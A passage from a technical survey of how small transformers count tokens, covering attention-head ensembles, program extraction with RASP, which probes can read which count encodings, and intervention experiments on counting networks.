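so a region with 30 ones looks to the decoder like one with 40. The 0s are also an imprecise reference at the training length. In random inputs of 512 tokens, their number typically deviates from its average by about 4%, which would shift a count of 50 by about two.

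These networks support the explanation for the BOS dispute. A network needs something whose amount stays constant while the count changes. A BOS token is the most reliable choice, but other features of the input can also serve. Many of them are constant when the input length is fixed, so test accuracy at that length cannot show which one the network relies on.

Golkar and colleagues also compared position codes. The most accurate networks had no position code, but networks without one often failed to learn a good solution. Rotary encoding, which rotates parts of each vector by an angle that depends on position, led to good solutions more often. The best network with rotary encoding relied mainly on the components that rotate most slowly, so it largely ignored position and used the same method as the best network without a code. Networks with learned absolute position embeddings did worse.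 These networks attended to particular positions, even though no position was special in this task, and only estimated the number of 1s.

### Comparing two counts with sixteen heads

A network with many heads could divide the counting among them. Zsámboki and colleagues studied this with a simpler task, deciding whether an input of 0s, 1s and 2s contains more 1s than 0s. Their main network has one attention layer with 16 heads, 32 embedding dimensions, and no feed-forward layer or position information. After giving the answer, it also has to output an end-of-sequence token.

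The training inputs contained up to 100 zeros and 100 ones, while the test inputs contained between 151 and 200 of each. The network almost always reached nearly perfect test accuracy. The ratio of ones to zeros is enough to answer the question, so this accuracy is not evidence that the network represents absolute counts.

To measure what each head contributes, Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a linear separator, a type of probe, to the head's output. The separator was more than 98% accurate for about half of the heads and little better than chance for about 40%. The successful heads work because they attend about equally to 0s and 1s and at least ten times less to 2s, so the ratio of 0s to 1s determines where their output falls on a line between two points.

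Failed heads either attend to the 2s, which adds noise, or attend almost entirely to one of the two relevant tokens. One head gave each 0 about 4,900 times as much attention as each 1. With equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the 0s receive 0.9998 of the attention given to these two tokens, and with twice as many 1s as 0s, they still receive 0.9996. The output still contains the information in principle, but the difference is too small for the fitted separator.

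The network's own output layer makes little use of any single good head. When Zsámboki and colleagues set all heads but one to zero, accuracy was 50% for nearly every head, and perfect accuracy required all 16. Most heads bias the output toward one of the two answers regardless of the input, and these biases balance out only when enough heads are active. According to Zsámboki and colleagues, the biases help determine when the network outputs the end token.

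Zero ablation may overstate how much the heads depend on each other, because it removes a head's bias along with its information about the counts. Mean ablation would keep the average bias and test the loss of information alone. Zsámboki and colleagues partly address this with a measure that ignores constant biases, by which groups of three or four heads separate the two cases almost perfectly. They conclude that the heads mostly solve the same problem in parallel, like members of an ensemble, instead of dividing the counting into parts.

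They also changed the attention weights directly, removing all attention to the 2s and setting the ratio of the attention to a 0 and to a 1 anywhere from 0.1 to 10. Every head's output then allowed nearly perfect separation, including the heads that had failed before. The attention pattern therefore determines whether a head's output contains the comparison. The experiment does not show how the network's answer would change, because they again measured success with a fitted separator instead of the network's own output layer.

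Zsámboki and colleagues give weights that in theory solve the task with one head and one embedding dimension. But none of their 650 training runs with a single one-dimensional head and one-dimensional embeddings produced a head whose output separated the test inputs perfectly. With 32-dimensional embeddings and the same one-dimensional head, 17 of 100 runs did. A failure near the lower edge of the grid by Behrens and colleagues could also mean that training did not reach a solution that exists.

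### A network with several counting methods

A single network can also count different token types in different ways. Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (May 2026) is a puzzle about how a trained transformer counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. The network has two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and 9,600 parameters, and its input symbols are the letters "a" to "j". One solution, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, finds four groups of symbols, each with its own head in the second layer.

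Only the group "c", "e", "i" and "j" works by weakening attention to the BOS token. Attention to BOS pushes the prediction towards low counts. Each of the four symbols, if present, changes the last position's query vector, which helps determine how strongly that position attends to each token. The attention score for BOS falls from 19.2 when none of the four is present to 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6 when one, two, three and four are present, and the predicted number rises by about one each time. For "b", a head instead attends to that symbol if it is present and to BOS if it is not.

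Mean ablation supports the division into groups. Ablating one of these heads reduced accuracy to 0% on inputs that contained symbols from its group but left it at 100% on other inputs. A researcher who tested only inputs of "c", "e", "i" and "j" would have concluded that the whole network counts by weakening attention to BOS.

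## Programs extracted from trained models

In the experiments so far, researchers started with a mechanism in mind and looked for signs of it in a trained network. Huang and colleagues instead derive a program from the weights by rewriting the whole network in a dialect of RASP and then shortening the result. Several of their tasks require counting, although none requires the network to output the count.

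### Rewriting a network as a program

The method applies to networks built like GPT-2, with a causal mask and a learned embedding for each position. Let $u_i$ be a one-hot vector for the token type at position $i$ and $r_i$ a one-hot vector for the position itself. The first layer receives $x_i = Eu_i + Pr_i$, where the matrices $E$ and $P$ hold the embeddings. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, and leaving out the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$, the attention score splits into four terms:

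$$s_{ij} = u_i^\top (E^\top M E)\,u_j + u_i^\top (E^\top M P)\,r_j + r_i^\top (P^\top M E)\,u_j + r_i^\top (P^\top M P)\,r_j .$$

The matrix $E^\top M E$ has one row and one column per token type, and each entry is the attention score from one type to another. If the matrix is a large multiple of the identity, each token attends to copies of itself, as relation-based counting requires. The matrix is much easier to read than the embeddings, whose $d$ components usually have no individual meaning. In later layers, every path through the network becomes a separate variable with its own matrices.

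Layer normalization prevents this split because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the contributions. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing the division with a constant factor has almost no effect on the network's answers. Under this assumption, they prove that the program computes exactly the same function as the network. In practice, they train the constants and check how often the answers stay the same.

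The exact program becomes far too long to read as layers are added. With four heads per layer, it has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because the heads add four averaged versions of every variable and the feed-forward layer then adds a transformed version of the original and of each average. The program starts with two variables, so 2,000 reach the fourth layer, where the four heads each have a separate score term for every pair of variables, adding up to 16 million lines for these terms alone.

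### Shortening the program

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues give each connection in the network a trainable gate. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the outputs near those of the original network. A closed gate replaces a signal with a learned constant that is the same at every position. Unlike zero ablation, this preserves any constant bias that a component contributes. They prune connections between whole components first and separate individual paths and score terms only later, which avoids writing out all 16 million lines.

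Huang and colleagues then compare the remaining matrices with a small library of primitives, such as the identity matrix or a matrix that selects the previous position. They use a similar library for feed-forward layers. They also try to split each feed-forward layer into smaller networks that read one variable each, and train these to reproduce the original behaviour. An extracted program can therefore contain parts that did not exist in the original network.

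Primitives replaced only 34% of the attention selections, 30% of the output projections and 19% of the feed-forward operations in the published programs. People had to interpret the rest from plots of the matrices or from sample inputs and outputs.

Huang and colleagues choose the shortest program that passes the 90% threshold for agreement with the original network. Agreement averages 95% after all the steps, but replacing matrices with primitives can push a program below the threshold. In one case, agreement fell from 92% to 80%.

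### Finding the most frequent letter

In one task, the network reads a string of letters between a BOS token and a separator and names the letter that occurs most often. The most frequent element task of Yehudai and colleagues asks for that letter's count instead. The extracted program has three lines:

1. Attend equally to all tokens so far and average their one-hot vectors.
2. Multiply each letter's share by 10,000 to get its output score, and ignore the shares of the special tokens.
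3. Apply softmax to the scores.

For the string "obro", the average covers six tokens, including BOS and the separator. The share of "o" is 2/6, so its score is 3,333, and "b" and "r" each have a share of 1/6 and a score of 1,667.

The first line computes a frequency vector, and the output depends on it directly, without a feed-forward layer. The program doesn't recover absolute counts, since proportions are enough to find the most frequent letter. Layer normalization is fairly harmless here because, just before the output, it scales all the scores at a position by the same factor, apart from a fixed bias.

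The networks had 256 dimensions for 26 letters, enough for orthogonal embeddings. The one-layer and four-layer networks both yielded this three-line program, so a single averaging step is enough to reproduce the deeper network's answers too. A network with one head and 16 dimensions, trained to find the more common of two bits, yielded an equivalent program.

The program is slightly more accurate than the one-layer network. The network was right on 98.4% of inputs of length 101 to 150, whereas the program's accuracy over all lengths up to 150 rounds to 100%. Replacing a learned matrix with an exact identity matrix probably removed small irregularities that caused errors. The program therefore explains how the network reaches correct answers but doesn't account for its errors.

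A program can also average over only part of the input. In another task, the input interleaves three bit strings, and the network reports the more common bit in each. The program from a four-layer network attends to every third position, so it computes a separate frequency vector for each string.

### The BOS share as a unit

Proportions are not enough when a task depends on an absolute number. One such task uses strings of opening and closing brackets nested at most four deep. The depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. At each position, the network has to mark every symbol that may come next. An opening bracket is allowed if the depth is below four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero.

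The extracted program again begins by averaging all tokens so far. After $n$ brackets, of which $c_a$ are opening and $c_b$ closing, the average covers $n+1$ tokens including BOS. A feed-forward operation then turns the three shares into three scores. Huang and colleagues find that it allows another opening bracket only if

$$\frac{c_a}{n+1} - \frac{c_b}{n+1} < 4\cdot\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The last fraction is the BOS share. Multiplying both sides by $n+1$ gives $c_a - c_b < 4$, which is the depth limit. The BOS share works as a unit because it is the share of exactly one token. Dividing any other share by it gives that token's count:

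| Brackets so far | Opening share | Closing share | BOS share | Difference | Difference divided by BOS share | Another opening bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 opening | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | allowed |
| 4 opening | 0.800 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 4 | not allowed |
| 4 opening, 1 closing | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 3 | allowed |
| 39 opening, 36 closing | 0.513 | 0.474 | 0.0132 | 0.0395 | 3 | allowed |
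| 52 opening, 48 closing | 0.515 | 0.475 | 0.0099 | 0.0396 | 4 | not allowed |

In the last two rows, the differences between the shares are nearly equal, but the correct answers are not the same. No fixed threshold on the difference could work at every length, since 0.500 and 0.0395 must count as allowed but 0.0396, which lies between them, must not.

In selector_width, the BOS weight encodes the count. In inventory-based counting, attention goes to all tokens, so the BOS share encodes the input length, and the count is the ratio of the token's share to the BOS share. This method can therefore work at varying lengths if the input has a BOS token. The feed-forward layer can compare a count with a threshold without dividing. To test whether a token occurs at least three times, it can subtract three times the BOS share from the token's share and check the sign.

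Other constructions for brackets use the same average without this unit. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a network for brackets without a depth limit that computes the depth divided by the position. That task depends only on the sign, which doesn't change when the depth is divided by a positive number. The construction in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) also computes depth divided by position, but then assigns each depth its own vector. This step also requires the length, which the construction's positional encodings can supply.

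The comparison becomes more sensitive to small errors as inputs get longer, because one level of depth changes the difference by only $1/(n+1)$. In the samples that Huang and colleagues show, the score for another opening bracket is 51 after two opening brackets, but only 2.5 to 2.7 in two long inputs with a BOS share of about 0.01. All these scores are positive and therefore mean "allowed", but the lower ones leave much less room for error.

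No primitive matched the feed-forward operation, so the rule with the factor of four comes from inspecting samples. Four samples have a depth of exactly four, with 4, 5, 6 and 7 opening brackets, and all four have negative scores for another opening bracket. This is good evidence for the rule, but the 99% agreement that Huang and colleagues report is for the program with the learned operation. They could test the rule by replacing that operation with it and measuring the agreement again.

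### Counting with unequal attention

The programs for depth limits of two and twelve are variants of the same algorithm, but their attention gives opening and closing brackets different weights. This need not cause errors. Suppose an opening bracket gets twice as much attention as a closing bracket or BOS. After two brackets of each kind, the shares are 4/7 for opening brackets, 2/7 for closing brackets and 1/7 for BOS. Halving the opening share before the comparison makes it equal to the closing share. The network with a depth limit of two answered correctly on all test inputs up to length 150.

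*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that in three-layer networks trained on brackets, attention in the first layer was close to uniform, but attention in the third layer varied widely between networks with the same architecture and training data. Someone looking only at attention maps might conclude that these networks use different methods.

An extracted program also includes what happens after attention. A head with uniform attention could be computing a frequency vector or doing nothing useful, and the attention pattern alone doesn't show which. In the program for the most frequent letter, the output scores come from the uniform average, and pruning confirms that the other parts aren't needed to reproduce the answers. The test also covers random inputs of many lengths, whereas an attention map shows one input at a time.

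However, the parts that pruning deletes may have been active, since the method can delete one of two redundant heads. Huang and colleagues repeated the pruning of 21 networks with different settings. For 17 networks, every accepted version either contained the published one or was contained in it. For the other four, at least one run kept a different set of connections, so the same network can have more than one adequate description.

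The method can also show that a network doesn't count tokens. One network had to accept strings of the letter "a" only if their length was even. Its program finds the position of the BOS token and compares it with the current position. Every token after BOS is an "a", so the distance between the two positions equals the count. This shortcut doesn't work for random bits, where the task is to determine whether the number of ones is even. The best network for that task was right on 63% of inputs with lengths from 101 to 150.

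### Which networks yield a program

Huang and colleagues trained all networks on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. They counted a network as generalizing if it was at least 90% accurate on lengths from 101 to 150.

| Tasks | Generalized | Program extracted if generalized | Program extracted if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

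This pattern fits a conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. For some of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues also examined networks that did not generalize, and could not extract programs from those either. Many of these networks were earlier checkpoints of ones that later succeeded, so they are not independent cases.

The figure for formal languages includes some very easy languages. Three of the nine programs use no attention, because the current token or a constant is enough to determine what may come next. Excluding those three languages, the method succeeded on six of eleven.

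Repeating the training with ten random seeds per task gave these results for the counting tasks:

| Task | Networks that generalized | Programs extracted | Different pruned networks | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More common bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| More common bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the first two tasks, training evidently leads to the same algorithm every time, even when different parts of the network carry it out. The third task is an exception to the overall pattern because two of its ten networks yielded programs although none generalized. Conversely, all ten networks trained to copy strings without repeated letter pairs generalized, but only seven yielded a program.

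### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues do not claim that their method works on every network. They argue that networks that fail on longer inputs may rely on heuristics that no short program describes. On this view, a failed extraction is evidence about the network rather than a defect in the method.

The test partly favours this result. It measures agreement on lengths up to 150, about two thirds of which are longer than any in training. If a network gives erratic answers to long inputs, a program has to reproduce those errors to pass. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. When they required agreement only up to length 50, three passed. For the other three, agreement was still almost zero once a constant replaced the division in layer normalization. Failure to generalize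 therefore explains some of the failed extractions, but these three networks seem to compute even their correct answers in a way that the method cannot simplify.

Huang and colleagues defend their assumption about layer normalization by arguing that it tends to hold for networks that generalize, so relying on it should rarely cause extraction to miss a program. Five languages are harder to reconcile with this argument. Networks generalized on them, but the assumption did not hold and extraction failed. One of the five fits the theory, because C-RASP, the dialect that researchers have linked to length generalization, cannot express it.

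Extraction failed for brackets with a depth limit of three, although a short program for this task exists. Changing the factor in the depth-four rule from four to three is enough to produce it. The trained network was right on all test inputs up to length 150. It may use that rule in a form that depends on layer normalization, or it may use another method, and the failed extraction doesn't show which. Normalization can help a network count, as the space-counting model of Shaffy and colleagues shows, so a network that needs it could still follow a simple algorithm that this dialect of RASP cannot express briefly.

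In slides on the work, Huang and colleagues restrict the method to networks that generalize and implement a RASP algorithm. They think an entire language model probably can't be reduced to a short program but may contain short subprograms for individual tasks. They leave the search for these to future work.

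## Which probes can read which encoding

Researchers can train probes on networks of any size, even where program extraction fails. But a low probe score can mean either that the count is absent or that the probe does not suit the encoding. The calculations below show what probe scores to expect for each encoding. They assume that every count occurs equally often and, unless stated otherwise, that the activations contain no noise.

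### Reciprocal encoding

Suppose the BOS weight is $x=1/(k+1)$ and nothing else in the activations depends on the count. A linear regression probe then fits $\hat{k}=wx+b$. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in $k$ that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. With a single input variable,

$$R^2=\frac{\big[\sum (x-\bar{x})(k-\bar{k})\big]^2}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2\,\sum (k-\bar{k})^2}.$$

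For counts from 1 to 10, this is $(-3.129)^2/(0.1500\times 82.5)=0.79$. For counts from 1 to 100, it is $(-116.2)^2/(0.4589\times 83{,}325)=0.35$.

Even 0.79 is a poor result for a task that requires exact answers. The best line for counts from 1 to 10 is $\hat{k}=9.71-20.86x$, which gives these predictions:

| True count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
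| Prediction | −0.7 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The linear fit's prediction rounds to the correct count only when the count is 7, even though every count has a different BOS weight. So a poor linear fit doesn't show that the count is absent.

A regression onto $1/(k+1)$ instead of $k$ fits perfectly, and taking the reciprocal and subtracting one recovers the count. A linear classifier also succeeds, because argmax can divide the range of a single number into one interval per count.

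Both of these probes need precise activations at high counts. A probe can tell a count of one from a count of two with an error of 0.08 in the BOS weight, but separating nine from ten requires an error below 0.005. The $R^2$ of a regression onto $1/(k+1)$ hides this problem, because small counts account for most of the variance. A probe that is exact for counts up to 20 and gives the same answer for every count from 21 to 100 still has an $R^2$ of 0.986 on the reciprocal. Researchers should therefore convert the predictions back to counts before scoring them.

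The linear fit also depends on how sharply attention separates matching from non-matching tokens. With ten tokens, reducing the score gap from a large value to 1 raises $R^2$ from 0.79 to 0.96 because the BOS weights lie closer to a straight line. But the weights also lie closer together, so noise could make low counts harder to tell apart.

A linear regression from the network's own output scores onto the count can fit just as poorly. In the one-hidden-unit construction by Behrens and colleagues, every output score is a linear function of the BOS weight, so a regression from the scores fits the count no better than a regression from the weight. The argmax over those scores is still always the correct count.

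The choice of probe can change the conclusion about how language models represent numbers. One study used linear regression and concluded that the models encode numbers linearly. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) later compared that probe with one based on sine waves, which recovered the numbers more accurately.

### Counting direction

If the magnitude along one direction is the count $k$ plus a constant, linear regression recovers $k$ exactly. It also extrapolates, since two counts are enough to determine a line. For example, a probe trained on counts from 1 to 5 correctly predicts a count of 10.

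This extrapolation applies to higher counts at the same input length. In the shared-vector construction, the constant contains $n(m+2)$, which grows with the input length $n$. With $m = 32$ token types, a probe trained on inputs of ten tokens would overestimate every count by 340 on inputs of twenty. The construction with a BOS token and no softmax avoids this error.

Layer normalization bends the line. In the space-counting model of Shaffy and colleagues, a count of $k$ ends up at an angle of $\arctan(\omega k)$ on an arc. With $\omega=0.1$, the component that grows with the count is

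$$r_k=\frac{0.1\,k}{\sqrt{1+0.01\,k^2}} .$$

A linear regression of $k$ on $r_k$ has an $R^2$ of 0.98 for counts from 1 to 10, but this is weaker evidence for a counting direction than it appears, because the probe underestimates large counts. It predicts 12 for a true count of 20 and never predicts more than 13.5, since $r_k$ cannot exceed one. Adding the other component of the arc improves the fit on the trained counts, but that component is also bounded, so the predictions still have a ceiling.

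In networks that normalize only the input to each layer, the residual stream keeps its original magnitude, so a researcher can fit one probe before normalization and another after it. If only the first probe extrapolates, the stream contains a counting direction, but normalization bends it into a curve before it reaches the next layer.

### One-hot count features

If a model uses one-hot features, with one feature per count, a linear regression probe can give the feature for 1 a weight of 1, the feature for 2 a weight of 2 and so on. It then reads every count in the training data exactly, as does a linear classifier. Neither result shows whether the model uses one-hot features or a counting direction.

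The difference appears when the training data omit a count. Suppose the probe trains on counts from 1 to 10 except 7. The one-hot feature for 7 is never active, so ridge regression gives it a weight of zero. If the other nine counts are equally frequent, the probe predicts their average, about 5.3, when the count is 7. A probe on a counting direction predicts 7. The probe on one-hot features fails because it had no chance to learn which feature stands for 7, so its failure isn't evidence about whether the network represents that count.

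Testing how well the count predicts the activations separates the two encodings without omitting any counts. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) recommends this test and calls it reverse predictivity. For a counting direction, a linear function of the count $k$ explains all the variation that the count causes. One-hot features for ten counts vary equally in nine independent directions, and a linear function of $k$ covers only one of them, so it explains 1/9 of the variance, or about 11%.

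This check is also useful after a wide feed-forward layer. The layer can compute many nonlinear functions of the BOS weight, and a linear probe can combine them into a nearly straight line. The paper points out more generally that a wide enough set of random nonlinear features makes almost any smooth quantity linearly readable. A good linear fit after such a layer is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a counting direction.

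### Frequency vector

A frequency vector contains the current token's count, but a linear probe that uses the same weights for every token cannot read that count, even when there are only two token types.

Take inputs of a fixed length $n$ that contain only A's and B's, and suppose attention is uniform. After the residual connection, the vector at an A that occurs $k$ times is

$$h_A(k)=\Big(1+\frac{k}{n}\Big)e_A+\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)e_B .$$

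In another input, where B occurs $k$ times, the vector at a B is

$$h_B(k)=\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)e_A+\Big(1+\frac{k}{n}\Big)e_B .$$

The average of these two vectors is $e_A+e_B$, whatever $k$ is. A linear probe's average prediction for two vectors equals its prediction for their average, so

$$\frac{\hat{k}\big(h_A(k)\big)+\hat{k}\big(h_B(k)\big)}{2}=w\cdot(e_A+e_B)+b .$$

If the probe were correct, the left side would equal $k$. But the right side is the same number for every count, so it can't equal both 1 and 2.

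A linear classifier fails for the same reason. It must score class 1 above class 2 at both $h_A(1)$ and $h_B(1)$, and therefore at their average. It must also score class 2 above class 1 at both $h_A(2)$ and $h_B(2)$, and therefore at their average. Both averages are $e_A+e_B$, so the two requirements contradict each other.

The proof holds for any embeddings, orthogonal or not. It also covers softmax attention that scores matching tokens higher by a fixed amount, which only replaces $k/n$ with another share. If A and B are equally common in the data at every count, the best shared regression always predicts the average count and has an $R^2$ of 0. The network could still solve the task perfectly, because its feed-forward layer selects the right component. The result also applies to the histogram solution by Yehudai and colleagues.

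A separate probe for each token type works. At positions that hold a B, and with orthonormal embeddings, the count is

$$k=n\,(e_B\cdot h-1).$$

In [A,B,D,D,B,B], the component along $e_B$ is 1.5 at the second position, so the formula gives $6\times(1.5-1)=3$. At the third position, which holds a D, the component is 0.5 and the formula gives −3. This is the number of B's minus the input length, not the number of D's. With a counting direction, a probe trained at the B's would correctly give 2 at this position. Applying one token's probe at another token's position therefore shows whether the tokens share a direction.

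The result also depends on where the researcher records the activations. In the hidden layer of the inventory-based network, only the unit for the current token is active, so the sum of all units is $k/n$. A shared linear probe is exact there but has an $R^2$ of 0 just before that layer.

### When the probe does the counting

A nonlinear probe with one hidden unit per token type can read the count from a frequency vector, but the probe itself has to select the share of the token being counted. Its success therefore shows that the activations contain the shares of all token types, without showing that the network has already selected the right one.

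A probe can do even more of the counting itself if a researcher averages the activations over all positions before fitting it. Averaging turns plain token embeddings into a frequency vector, so a probe for the number of B's succeeds at a fixed sequence length even on embeddings from before the first attention layer, where the network has not yet combined any tokens.

Running the same probe on the embeddings exposes this error. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) runs this control on a small transformer that processes sequences of 100 tokens drawn from four token types. One probe uses the activation at position 64 to predict how many times a token has occurred so far. After the first layer, it gives the exact count on all test examples with the chosen current token. Given only the current token's embedding, it is right about 10% of the time, so the network must compute the count.

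*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced another way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. A control task gives every word type a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

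They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate at tagging parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorize nearly all the random labels. Its tagging accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

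This control doesn't work well for counting. Suppose each token type gets a random label from 1 to 10. In a small network with orthonormal embeddings, the residual stream still contains the current token's embedding, so a linear classifier can learn these labels perfectly. A classifier that correctly reads the count from the BOS weight would then have a selectivity of zero. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the original control tasks because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes. A token's count also changes from one input to the next, so memorizing one label per token type is not the main risk.

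Shuffling the counts among the training examples is a better check for overfitting. The probe then has nothing to learn, so it should do no better than chance on correctly labelled test data. But shuffling also breaks the link between the count and the input length, so a probe that reads only the length would drop to chance too. The control therefore can't distinguish it from a probe that reads the count.

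### Length and position

Longer inputs usually contain more copies of each token, so a probe can predict the count from the length. Running counts in a network with a causal mask have the same problem. If four tokens are equally likely, the running count of one of them averages a quarter of the position. Over positions 1 to 100, position alone predicts this count with an $R^2$ of 0.85.

In some datasets, a word's count cannot be separated from the length of the list. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, trained probes on 13 prompts that repeat one word between 3 and 15 times. The number of repetitions is also the length of the list, so an $R^2$ above 0.99 shows that the activations contain at least one of the two but not which.

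Several changes to the data or the labels can separate them:

- **Fixed-length inputs.** Length cannot help the probe if it never varies, and neither can position if the probe always reads the same one.
- **A length-only baseline.** Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, probed models that count repeated actions in videos, where clips with more repetitions tend to last longer. A predictor that saw only the duration had an average relative error of 0.57, compared with 0.30 for the probe. They also made synthetic clips that all last four seconds.
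- **Shuffling within each length or position.** *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. A probe can still learn the average label at each position, so the control shows how much of the score comes from position. On the prompts used by Venkatesh, shuffling within each length would change nothing, because each length has only one count.
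- **A target that does not grow.** In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, some probes predict the number of one token minus the number of its opposite. This difference averages zero at every position, so knowing the position does not help to predict it.

When all sequences have the same length, a token's share determines its count, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Varying the length may not be enough to tell which one the network uses. One experiment in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* used probes with the same weights at nine positions. These probes could read both the running difference and that difference divided by the position, so the results did not show which of the two the network uses.

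A stricter test is to train the probe on inputs of one length and apply it to inputs of another without refitting. Suppose B occurs four times among 20 tokens. B's component of the frequency vector is then 0.2, and a probe trained on that component with ten-token inputs predicts a count of 2. A probe on the BOS weight predicts 4, provided the score gap is large enough to suppress the leak.

### Held-out tokens and held-out counts

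To test whether a probe depends on particular tokens, a researcher can train it at positions that hold some token types and test it at positions that hold others. A probe that reads the BOS weight, a shared counting direction or one-hot count features passes this test. A probe that reads a frequency vector fails because each type has its own direction, and a probe that has memorized labels also fails. Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on a control task cannot exceed chance for word types that did not occur in training. A probe that passes may still be using sequence length, which is the same whichever token the position holds.

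Leaving some counts out of a probe's training data and then testing the probe on them helps reveal the shape of the encoding. This requires a regression probe, because a classifier never learns to predict a class that is missing from its training data. Leaving out a count in the middle distinguishes one-hot features from a counting direction, and leaving out all the high counts distinguishes a straight line from a curve.

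Venkatesh's probes happened to pass the first of these tests because the dataset was small. Each count occurred in only one prompt, and each probe trained on 12 prompts and predicted the thirteenth, so every test count was new. A probe that always predicts the average of its 12 training counts has an $R^2$ of $1-(13/12)^2=-0.17$, which is the score Venkatesh reports for the embedding layer. Purely one-hot features would produce the same score, so the high scores in later layers rule out a purely one-hot encoding, but they cannot separate count from length.

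*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) ran both tests on language models that report the number of items in a list. A probe trained without one count between 11 and 14 still recovered that count more than 70% of the time. When a probe was trained on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested on lists of 11 to 15, its average prediction stayed near 9.9 and no prediction rounded to the correct count. Pure one-hot features would fail the first test and a straight counting direction would pass the second, so neither fits both results. A curve fits both, as do features that each respond to several neighbouring counts. We can't tell from the probe scores alone which of these the models use.

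### Expected results for each encoding

The table assumes exact encodings and a fixed input length unless it states otherwise.

| Encoding | Probe | Expected result | Test that separates it from its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal, $1/(k+1)$ | Linear regression onto $k$ | $R^2$ of 0.79 for counts 1 to 10 and 0.35 for 1 to 100 | Change the target to $1/(k+1)$: the fit becomes exact |
| Reciprocal, $1/(k+1)$ | Regression onto $1/(k+1)$, or a linear classifier | Exact, but sensitive to noise at high counts | Compare steps between neighbouring counts: they shrink as the count rises |
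| Counting direction | Linear regression onto $k$ | Exact, including counts above the training range | Train on low counts and test on high ones |
| Counting direction after layer normalization | Linear regression onto $k$ | Good on trained counts, with a ceiling above them | Repeat the probe before normalization |
| One-hot count features | Linear regression or classifier | Exact on trained counts, uninformative on others | Omit a middle count: regression predicts the average of the rest |
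| Frequency vector | One linear probe for all token types | $R^2$ of 0 if the data treat all types alike | Fit a separate probe for each type: the count becomes readable |
| Frequency vector | A separate linear regression for each type | Exact at the training length | Apply B's probe at a D: the reading follows the number of B's |
| Length or position, without a count | Linear regression onto $k$ | High if counts grow with length or position | Vary the count while length and position stay fixed: the reading does not change |

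## Probing and intervention results, from small models to language models

Researchers have now applied both probes and interventions to the same networks in several counting tasks, and the results do not always agree.

### Carrying a count forward or recomputing it

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks to reproduce a quantity without naming it. Each input consists of a BOS token, between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger token. The network must then output one response token for each demonstration token, followed by an end token.

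Two kinds of algorithm would work. A network could keep a running count, adding one for every demonstration token, subtracting one for every response token, and stopping at zero. Or it could process the whole sequence again at every step, assigning +1 to each demonstration token and −1 to each response token, and add up the values.

Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and pass a single vector from step to step, learned to keep a running count when demonstrations and responses were different tokens. To test this, Grant and colleagues searched for a rotation of the vector that puts the count into a small block of components. They copied only that block from one run into another and checked whether the number of responses changed as predicted. Looking at single neurons did not reliably show where the count was stored. In one network, two neurons clearly tracked the count, but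 copying both into another run transferred the count in only 40% of trials.

When demonstrations and responses were the same token, no rotation isolated the count well. A more flexible linear map did, with over 95% success, but it worked for two different programs, one with a single running count and one with separate counts for demonstrations and responses. The single count is the difference between the separate ones, so a linear map can construct it from them. This kind of intervention shows that a researcher can control the count, but it doesn't identify which variables the network stores.

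In transformers with two layers and one head, Grant and colleagues replaced the entire vector at one position after the first layer with one from another run. If later positions relied on a running count in that vector, the rest of the output would follow the other run. In 96% of trials, the network instead continued as it would have without the change. The figure was 95% for networks trained on inputs with randomly inserted filler tokens, which weaken the link between count and position.

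The architecture explains this result. To update a running count, each position needs the finished count from the previous position, so the count can advance only one position per layer. Two layers are too few to carry it along a sequence of 20 tokens. The replaced vector may still have contained a count that a probe could read, because the experiment only shows that later positions did not depend on it.

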